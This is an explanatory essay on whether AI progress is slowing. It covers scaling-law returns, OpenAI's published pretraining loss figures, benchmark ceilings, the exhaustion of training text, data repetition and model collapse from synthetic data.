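Hospitals, for example, can have good reason to be cautious about AI. The software company Epic sold American hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use. People could learn this only by using the tool in real hospitals, and that experience takes time to collect.

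Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some tasks leave little room for superhuman skill. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. As with the loss floor, randomness sets a limit, and even a perfect forecaster will often be wrong about an event that is partly random. This part of their view is about AI's abilities, so results from new models can refute it. The slow spread of electric motors is also an imperfect guide to how fast AI will spread, because a company can give software to millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a chatbot is very different from reorganising work around it. By August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

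### The 2026 restatement

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect broad benefits from it, but think human and organisational change will set the pace. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and benefit. They place many AI chief executives in the quadrant that takes the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks, citing the prediction of a century's progress in a few years as an example.

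That placement is a little unfair to Amodei, who made the prediction and lists human permission and slow experiments among the obstacles. The disagreement is over how quickly a very capable AI could get around them. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation to study the question. Its subjects include the prospect of AI improving itself, which they take seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

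They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but nobody can quickly check whether a company chose the right strategy or a ministry wrote a good law. This matters for training because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. If the only reliable score is what happens over the next five years, the model has to wait that long for feedback. Slow institutions could then hold back AI's capabilities as well as its uses.

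The distinction also suggests why successes in mathematics do not settle the argument about benefits. Much economically valuable work is open-ended. But developers may find better ways to score such work, which would narrow the gap.

### What follows for policy

On the normal-technology view, benefits would keep growing for decades even if every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, because organisations would still be learning to use the existing ones. The argument about data and cost does not cover this case. If next year's models were vastly better, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect quick effects in programming and slow ones in medicine, whereas anyone who had predicted that progress would stall would have to explain the improvement. The AI100 panel reports that AI is absent from national economic statistics, which is consistent with both accounts.

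If technical limits bind soon, a cap on the size of training runs would give up little benefit, because the forbidden runs would have added little. The cap might also achieve little. Hooker has argued against regulating models by their training compute, as the European Union does above 10^25 FLOP, because a small model with good methods can overtake a large one. Anthropic has raised related worries about limits on pretraining. As Lorica describes them, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could use the delay to find better training methods. A natural shortage of data would push companies in the same directions.

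Kapoor and colleagues, who hold the normal-technology view, favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient to harm. They see aligning AI systems as only one defence among several. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, recounts their example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. The useful response is to ask whether the trials could work differently. Neely, who advises organisations on such changes, concedes that hurried reform can remove controls that people later wish they had kept.

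Slow institutions can make a pause in AI development harmless if they have a backlog, but not if they are slow only because each case takes a long time. Suppose every trial takes eight years and can begin at once. A drug that AI finds in 2027 reaches patients in 2035, and a one-year pause moves that to 2036. Now suppose that hospitals can start only 100 trials a year and that 500 drugs are already waiting. A drug found in 2027 begins its trial in 2032. If a pause means that nobody finds it or any other new drug until 2028, it joins a queue of 400 and still begins its trial in 2032, so the pause does not delay it.

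## Whether larger training runs still bring gains

Whether AI is approaching a technical limit depends largely on how much the next, larger training run improves it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that AI has improved very quickly over time but very slowly relative to the resources developers put in.

### The price of a lower loss

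Ord rewrites the 2020 compute law, under which halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, to make the cost easier to see. If a model's accuracy means one divided by its loss, then

compute = k × accuracy^20

where k is a constant. The exponent is 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists are used to problems whose cost grows with the second or third power of some quantity. They would rarely call a problem tractable if its cost grew with the twentieth. Ord adds that the 2022 results look even worse, because each further improvement costs more than a power law would predict.

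GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Users noticed a large improvement each time, but Ord points out that one would hope for a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources. In his view, the returns are poor, and the smoothness of the scaling laws proves only that those returns are predictable.

Some of this steepness comes from Ord's choice of loss as the measure. In his example, a million times the compute halves the loss, from 6 to 3, but cuts perplexity about twentyfold, from about 400 to about 20. Even a twentyfold improvement is small for so much extra compute, but nobody has shown which measure is closer to what users care about.

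Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that the compute used for training was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about twelve a year, so a millionfold increase would take only about five and a half years.

Ord objects that better algorithms have shrunk the constant in front but have not improved the scaling itself, so if higher quality required exponentially more compute before, it still does. Davidson (2026) qualifies this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, noting that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. An improvement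 like that changes the exponent as well as the constant. With Davidson's numbers, the exponent in the 2020 compute law would rise from 0.050 to about 0.056, and halving the loss would take about 260,000 times the compute instead of a million.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* (2024) that returns to scale have always been poor, and that the phrase "diminishing returns" is informative only if it means results worse than the known power laws predict. This suggests testing a larger run by comparing the finished model's loss with the loss that the fitted curve predicts. If the two match, scaling is working as expected, however expensive it is, but if the model does much worse, something new has gone wrong.

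Ord also concedes that AI's effect on the world may grow much faster than its accuracy. He thinks this explains why Sutskever and Amodei found the scaling laws so encouraging. A large company could afford training runs thousands of times bigger than any before, and the resulting models might replace more than half of all human labour. If revenue rises fast enough as accuracy improves, the income from each generation of models can pay for the next until power, chips or data run out. Ord's paradox therefore strongly supports the claim that scaling is inefficient, but gives much less reason to think its benefits are running out.

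### The disappointments of late 2024

Gwern's test would have been useful in November 2024, when several news reports suggested that scaling had stopped working. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3 and was not reliably better at coding. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic was having trouble with its largest Claude 3.5 model. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the pessimism by posting that there was no wall.

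These reports compared the new models with their developers' hopes. They did not give the compute used to train each model or the loss that a scaling law would have predicted, so readers could not tell whether the scaling law had failed or the developers had hoped for too much.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not top the benchmarks. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens to use it through the API, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Less than two months after the release, the company announced that it would remove the model from the API.

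The larger training run for GPT-4.5 did bring gains. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4.5's pretraining loss was about 0.876, compared with about 0.904 for GPT-4o. It scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, ten points above GPT-4o, though o3 reached 149 with a higher loss than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had meanwhile found a better way to spend its money, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had improved o3 by more.

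### Thirteen models on the same code

OpenAI decided to make the loss figures public. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released measurements for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

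OpenAI scored the models on its own code, which it had kept out of training. Public tests are less trustworthy for this purpose because models trained on the internet have often already seen the questions or close variants of them, according to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs. OpenAI had relied on its private code for the same reason when it evaluated GPT-4.5.

The table combines oaoage's figures with those in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

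| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| A later model, which began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |

These losses can be compared with one another but not with the Chinchilla figures, which come from different text. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is a substantial gain in compression. A model with the higher loss could compress the code to about 1.43 bits per token, and one with the lower loss to about 1.10.

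Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and post-training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, GPT-6.2 was much better, and an unreleased model was better still.

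Cotra and Denain and their co-author at METR got the rates given earlier, 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 after it, by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. The ratio between the two rates depends on the method. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times faster.

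The loss fell by an average of 0.022 a year in the earlier years, but the decline was uneven. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other, and then barely moved. The decline in 2026 was therefore partly a return to an earlier pace.

Measured from GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, to the model with a loss of 0.76, which existed by November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.07 a year. That is about three times the earlier average, rather than seven times. The first improvements of 2026 brought OpenAI's main models back to the level it had already reached with GPT-4.5, which was too expensive for most customers.

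Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data to confirm that pretraining never hit a wall and only became less exciting than reinforcement learning. The recent figures clearly support the first claim. But OpenAI's chart plots loss by date, so it shows only that the company's models got better at prediction. It doesn't show whether each additional unit of compute achieved more or less than before. Raschka would also like to see the loss plotted against training compute, which is necessary to apply Gwern's test.

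For the same reason, the years of flat loss do not prove that scaling had failed. OpenAI might have used its better methods to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction, and a chart of loss over time would not show that gain. GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4, but its launch price per input token was a sixth of GPT-4's.

### Why the loss stood still and then fell

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI caught up after a long delay. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), pieces together this account from public information in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2. Outside estimates suggest that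 a very large training run takes three to four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more larger runs, possibly overlapping. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then used computing capacity that had been growing all along.

Gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming to know that it happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out. This explanation also fits the timing of GPT-5.5, which only matched a loss that OpenAI had reached a year earlier.

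A rough calculation makes the catch-up explanation more plausible. If the loss on OpenAI's code followed the exponent in the 2020 compute law, reducing it from 0.91 to 0.76 would take (0.91/0.76)^20, or about 37 times the compute. At the fourfold annual growth that Ord cites, that would take a little over two and a half years, and more than three and a half years passed between the release of GPT-4 and Pachocki's post. Code may follow a different exponent from the web text used in 2020, so the true multiple could be several times higher or lower. But if the estimate is roughly right, ordinary growth in compute could account for the whole decline since GPT-4, and the years when the loss stayed flat are harder to explain.

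Better algorithms probably contributed too. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking personally, thinks gains in compute efficiency make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of efficiency and scale, because OpenAI hasn't published how much compute each model used or the results of training with old methods on new hardware. Davidson's point makes this harder, because if a method works well only in very large runs, its benefit appears only when a company can afford such a run, at the same time as the gain from scale.

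AI systems may also have sped up the research. This explanation has the largest implications, because better AI might then keep speeding up the research that improves it, whereas a company can only catch up once. There is little evidence for it so far. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

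In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused two accelerations in AI progress. Measured by capability indices, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and so did that of Anthropic, which adopted the method later, in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents with the second acceleration, but nobody credited them with the first, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Reinforcement learning does not change pretraining loss, so this argument does not explain the fall in that loss, but it is a reason not to treat every acceleration as a sign that AI is improving itself.

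Finally, the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. He adds that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. GPT-4o uses a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4. With a larger vocabulary the average token is longer, so the same code contains fewer tokens and each one is harder to predict.

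If the new vocabulary encodes the sample in 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal about 0.86 per old token, clearly better than GPT-4's 0.91. This correction would show more improvement in the flat years and a smaller acceleration. It would not remove the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI switched to shorter tokens that year. Measuring the loss per character would avoid the problem.

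Measured gains can also depend on the choice of test material. Raschka mentions the choice of how much code to include in the training data as one source of gains. If OpenAI increased the share of code, its models would get better at predicting code, but not necessarily anything else.

In early December Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which helps to choose between these explanations. Each company measures its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

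This makes a pure artifact unlikely, because a quirk of OpenAI's code sample would not affect Anthropic's results. It also fits the catch-up account, since it suggests the long flat stretch was largely OpenAI's own problem. Help from AI would presumably have reached both companies at about the same time, so it may explain the smaller acceleration they share, but probably not the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve.

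If OpenAI has been catching up, it would have no backlog of improvements left once it caught up, and its loss should fall more slowly in 2027. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the decline should continue or steepen. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once losses enter a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's rate of 0.156 a year, a developer would reach that window from a loss of 0.76 in roughly five or six months. But nobody has a good record of forecasting what models can do at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart.

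### Why capability indices show no sudden break

Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026 that matches the one in OpenAI's loss, a measure of error in predicting text. One might expect test scores to rise faster if models suddenly became much better at predicting text.

OpenAI's scores in Epoch AI's index give a sense of the contrast. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December, the company's best score rose from 150.0 to 155.1, or about 15 points a year. By the release of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it had reached 161.7, a rise of about 18 points a year. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the two rates are not clearly different. The comparison also stops before GPT-6.2, so it misses much of the fall in loss.

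According to Epoch AI, growth in the index sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, during a period when OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. Todd notes that people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December 2026, in a research note that they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's full reports. According to Techkoll, they propose that a model's capability depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how effectively it uses many tokens. A model that uses a long answer well can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, even if it predicts individual tokens no better than before. The balance between these two abilities has changed over the years in OpenAI's models, and both indices let models write as much as is useful.

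A hypothetical example shows how the discrepancy could arise. Suppose that in 2025 better prediction adds nothing to the index and better use of long answers adds 15 points. In 2026 better prediction adds 10 points and better use of long answers adds 5. The index rises by 15 points in both years and shows no break, even though better prediction has gone from contributing nothing to contributing two-thirds of the gain.

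One of Epoch AI's results fits this idea. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found one in three of them, around the time that reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so a model has less opportunity to turn extra effort into a better answer. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tests of this kind. A fairly simple way to check the METR note would be to compare such restricted tests with the broad indices. If the note is right, the recent improvement in prediction should be easier to see on the restricted tests.

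Evidence from open-weight models, which anyone can download, suggests that pretraining still accounts for much of the progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), found that with pretraining loss held constant, these models' scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). The other half or so of the progress accompanied lower loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web text, which makes it less likely that code is a special case. Ivanov is unsure how far the result applies to companies such as OpenAI, whose best models cannot be downloaded.

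### Tests with a maximum score

People who think AI is reaching a plateau often point to individual benchmarks on which newer models gain less and less. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is a typical case. Understanding AI lists scores of 32.4 percent for GPT-2, 43.9 for GPT-3, 86.4 for GPT-4, 88.7 for GPT-4o and 90.2 for GPT-4.1. The score rose by more than 42 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by less than 4 over the next two years.

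But about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 93 percent. GPT-4 was 6.6 points below that limit and GPT-4.1 was 2.8 points below it. By this measure, GPT-4.1 made fewer than half as many avoidable mistakes as GPT-4. Companies then stopped reporting the score, presumably because it was no longer very informative.

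Any test with a maximum score produces the S-shaped curve described earlier, which researchers often write as

score = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−x))

Here g is the score from random guessing, c is the highest score the curve allows, and x is the model's ability compared with the difficulty of the test. Suppose guessing earns 10 percent, the highest score is 95 percent, and ability rises by the same amount with each generation of models.

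| Ability relative to the test (x) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in percent | 11.5 | 20.1 | 52.5 | 84.9 | 93.5 | 94.8 |

Ability grows as much in the last step as in each middle step, but the score rises about 32 points in each middle step and only about 1 in the last. Someone who saw only the right-hand half of the table might conclude that the models had nearly stopped improving.

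The two fixed values in this example are close to those of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer choices per question. A paper from December 2025 fitted a curve to models' scores on it and estimated a ceiling near 95 percent. The estimate is useful for deciding when to retire the test, but it is weak evidence about AI in general because faulty questions can easily account for the last few points. It would be stronger evidence if models kept failing the same valid questions however much compute developers used.

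Other limits have changed over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a paper from February 2026, estimates the best score that models reach on various tasks for a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits S-shaped curves to the scores of older models and checks them against newer ones. On most tasks the limit stayed about the same, but in mathematical reasoning newer models kept exceeding it. An investor or regulator who had used the older curve to predict mathematical performance from training compute would have guessed too low.

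## Whether training data will run out

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, so a shortage of text had not yet stopped models from improving. A shortage could still do so, because making models larger cannot remove the error caused by limited data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

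### Counting the world's text

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the data stock. It puts public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in for the public web. The index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. They report a median of 510 trillion because they simulated the whole range of uncertainty in these figures. The index alone could have anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

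They then adjusted for quality and repetition. They judged that between 10 and 40 percent of the text left after removing duplicates is good enough to use. Developers can also train on the same text several times, and the team counted this as multiplying the supply by about three to five. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and tripling that gives about 300 trillion, of which only a third is unique text.

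The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The team averaged this trend with a forecast based on future compute. Their median estimate was that developers would fully use the stock in 2028, with an 80 percent chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032.

When training data would run out depends on how developers train their models. Many use far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. Meta used about ten times that ratio for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. If developers used five times Chinchilla's ratio, the stock of text would last until 2027, and at a hundred times it would have run out in 2025.

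Models could keep improving for a while after developers had used all the available text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging models while the text stays fixed could still bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute, after which the loss would level off. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, with its published constants, limited data would add only about 0.04 to the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens.

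### The 2022 forecast and the situation in 2026

In an earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues in the same group expected high-quality text to run out much sooner, in 2024 and almost certainly before 2026. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it because they assumed that good training text was roughly half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can be trained on the same text more than once without much harm raised it by another factor of two to five.

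The forecast failed mainly because it underestimated the supply of data. The paper also warned that the forecast rested on unrealistic assumptions, including no major innovations in data efficiency, and it gave only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040. It did not predict that AI would stall, although some people cite it as a failed prediction of a stall.

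The period given in the 2024 forecast has begun, but leading developers rarely disclose the size of their training sets. In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that they contain tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A rough calculation gives a similar range. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate that training GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, took nearly 10^27 operations. Training with that much compute would use about 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 180 trillion at 200 tokens per parameter.

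The lower figure matches the 2024 trend, in which 10 trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year would become 58 trillion after two years. If the trend continues, the 300 trillion tokens would last about two more years starting from the lower figure, or about seven months from the higher one. Both figures would be too high if OpenAI spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning. They also include repeated and synthetic text, so they don't show how much human writing the company has used.

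Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thinks the supply of public text has already run out. As reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix in *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026), she says that scaling laws still hold, and that people talk about them less because there is no more public text to crawl. She proposes merging thousands of specialised models, each trained on good local data. But a company that has collected the whole public web may still be able to learn more from it.

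Some languages and subjects are much closer to the limit than English web text. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If that share applies to tokens, the indexed web holds fewer than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before any filtering. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports acute shortages of high-quality code, mathematics and medical data. The medical shortage matters for hopes that AI will help fight disease, because more ordinary web pages do not replace patient data.

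### Reading the same text again

If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the useful supply of text postpones the point at which it runs out by only about nine and a half months.

The cheapest remedy is repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula:

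effective data = U + U × H × (1 − e^(−R/H))

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and H is a fitted constant of about 15 that sets how fast repeated text loses value.

| Passes over the text | 1 | 4 | 16 | 40 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth, as a multiple of U | 1 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 14.9 | 16 |

Training a model four times on the same text works nearly as well as training it once on four times as much text. Further repetition helps less and less, and no amount of it can match training once on more than 16 times as much text.

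Newer measurements are less favourable to heavy repetition. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated training directly with training on fresh text and found that a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. But further passes can do harm, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss.

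They also calculated how many passes over the same text it takes for repeated tokens to average half the value of fresh ones. With 20 tokens per parameter, it takes about five and a half passes, and the text is then worth roughly 3.3 times a single pass. With 300 tokens per parameter, it takes about ten and a half passes, and the text is worth roughly 5.8 times a single pass. Epoch AI's multiplier of three to five therefore looks reasonable.

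It may be too generous for much larger models. When Chai and Xiong held the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers would face the same situation if they ran out of new text while their models kept growing. But *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that larger models did best with somewhat more repetition of high-quality text in particular subjects. Chai and Xiong attribute such contradictions to differences in what each team holds fixed. If the text grows along with the model, the best number of passes barely changes.

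Developers already repeat training data in moderation. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. The team chose this after finding that repeating good text could work better than a single pass over a larger, lower-quality collection.

### More compute for the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With the usual training recipe, making more passes over the text or adding parameters lowered the loss at first, then raised it because the models were memorising the text. The lowest loss with this recipe was 3.75.

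The first change was to strengthen weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. The best value for large models was more than 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions (ensembling). With both changes, the estimated limit was 3.17. Matching that with the usual recipe would have taken 5.17 times as much text.

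That figure is for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. It had 7 billion parameters in total, whereas under the Chinchilla rule a model trained on 200 million tokens would have 10 million. The final model can be smaller than the ensemble, however. They trained a single model with 300 million parameters on the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83 percent of that ensemble's advantage.

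They saved more data when they further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a model given ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens. They reported a 17.5-fold saving in data.

The pretraining experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves predict the same saving at larger scales, but frontier training sets are tens of thousands of times larger, so this is a guess. If the factor of 5.17 held at that scale, it would offset a little under two years of growth in training sets at the recent rate.

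### Choosing better text

Villalobos and colleagues did not think better data selection would help much, because studies had found only modest gains. Later evidence suggests they underrated it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says improvements in data quality might account for most of what researchers had called algorithmic progress, though changing the assumptions can shift some estimates nearly tenfold.

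In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared the gains from better training text with the gains from better model designs. They trained models on many combinations of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with designs ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. With a training budget of 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect on scores as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute.

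At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection already contained about 9 billion tokens, so the twelvefold gain came mostly from better text rather than more text.

If that result also holds for the largest models, a shortage of good text would threaten the main source of progress in pretraining. The collections that Patel and Han compared are mostly different selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. Once developers had found the best part of the web, further progress would have to come from new text or from model design, which contributed much less. Patel and Han raise this possibility but say they have no particular reason to expect it, since they did not test synthetic data.

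There are good reasons to doubt that the ratio holds at the frontier. GPT-6 Astra used about 100 million times as much compute as their largest runs. Small models have little capacity, so junk in the training text harms them more. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a web archive, and the unfiltered version went from worst to best as compute increased. Small experiments also understate the benefit of design improvements that, as Davidson noted, help large runs more than small ones. Some of those improvements made large runs possible by preventing training from breaking down.

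The two gains also overlap. When Patel and Han changed text and design together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains, 12 and 3.7, would give 44-fold. The experiment is convincing evidence that text quality matters a great deal for small models on easy tests, but it does not establish how much of the progress of frontier models came from data.

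### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on other models' output may inherit their errors and omissions.

Suppose one text in a thousand contains a certain rare idiom, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 texts, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the idiom. If none does, a second model trained only on those texts cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on its predecessor's output. Each generation loses more rare material by chance in this way.

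Researchers call this model collapse, and Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) says the model gradually forgets the original data and ends up producing homogeneous, often meaningless output. The web is already filling with AI-generated text. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew finding that more than a third of web pages published since the launch of ChatGPT show signs of AI authorship.

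Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoid collapse if developers add synthetic text to the real text instead of replacing it. In the example, the idiom survives because every generation still reads the original texts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) supports this distinction by proving, for a simplified statistical model, that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replaces all real data in every generation. It also finds that collapse is no longer inevitable when even 1 percent of the data is real.

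*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers use eight definitions. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone counts, even though the model can still be useful. Others require the model to lose rare cases or begin producing material unlike anything in the real data.

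The share of real text in the training data may matter, as well as whether there is any. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adapted the Gerstgrasser design so that the real share falls from 100 percent to 15 percent over six stages, which is closer to what might happen on the web. Developers have some protection because they can keep using archives from before late 2022.

Recent experiments test synthetic text that developers produce on purpose. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Models trained only on rephrased web text, which another model had produced, learned no faster than models trained on the original. But models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the training set was large. Models trained on mixtures that included textbooks written entirely by models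 showed signs of collapse after a single generation. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes another collection of synthetic text, reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on ordinary web data.

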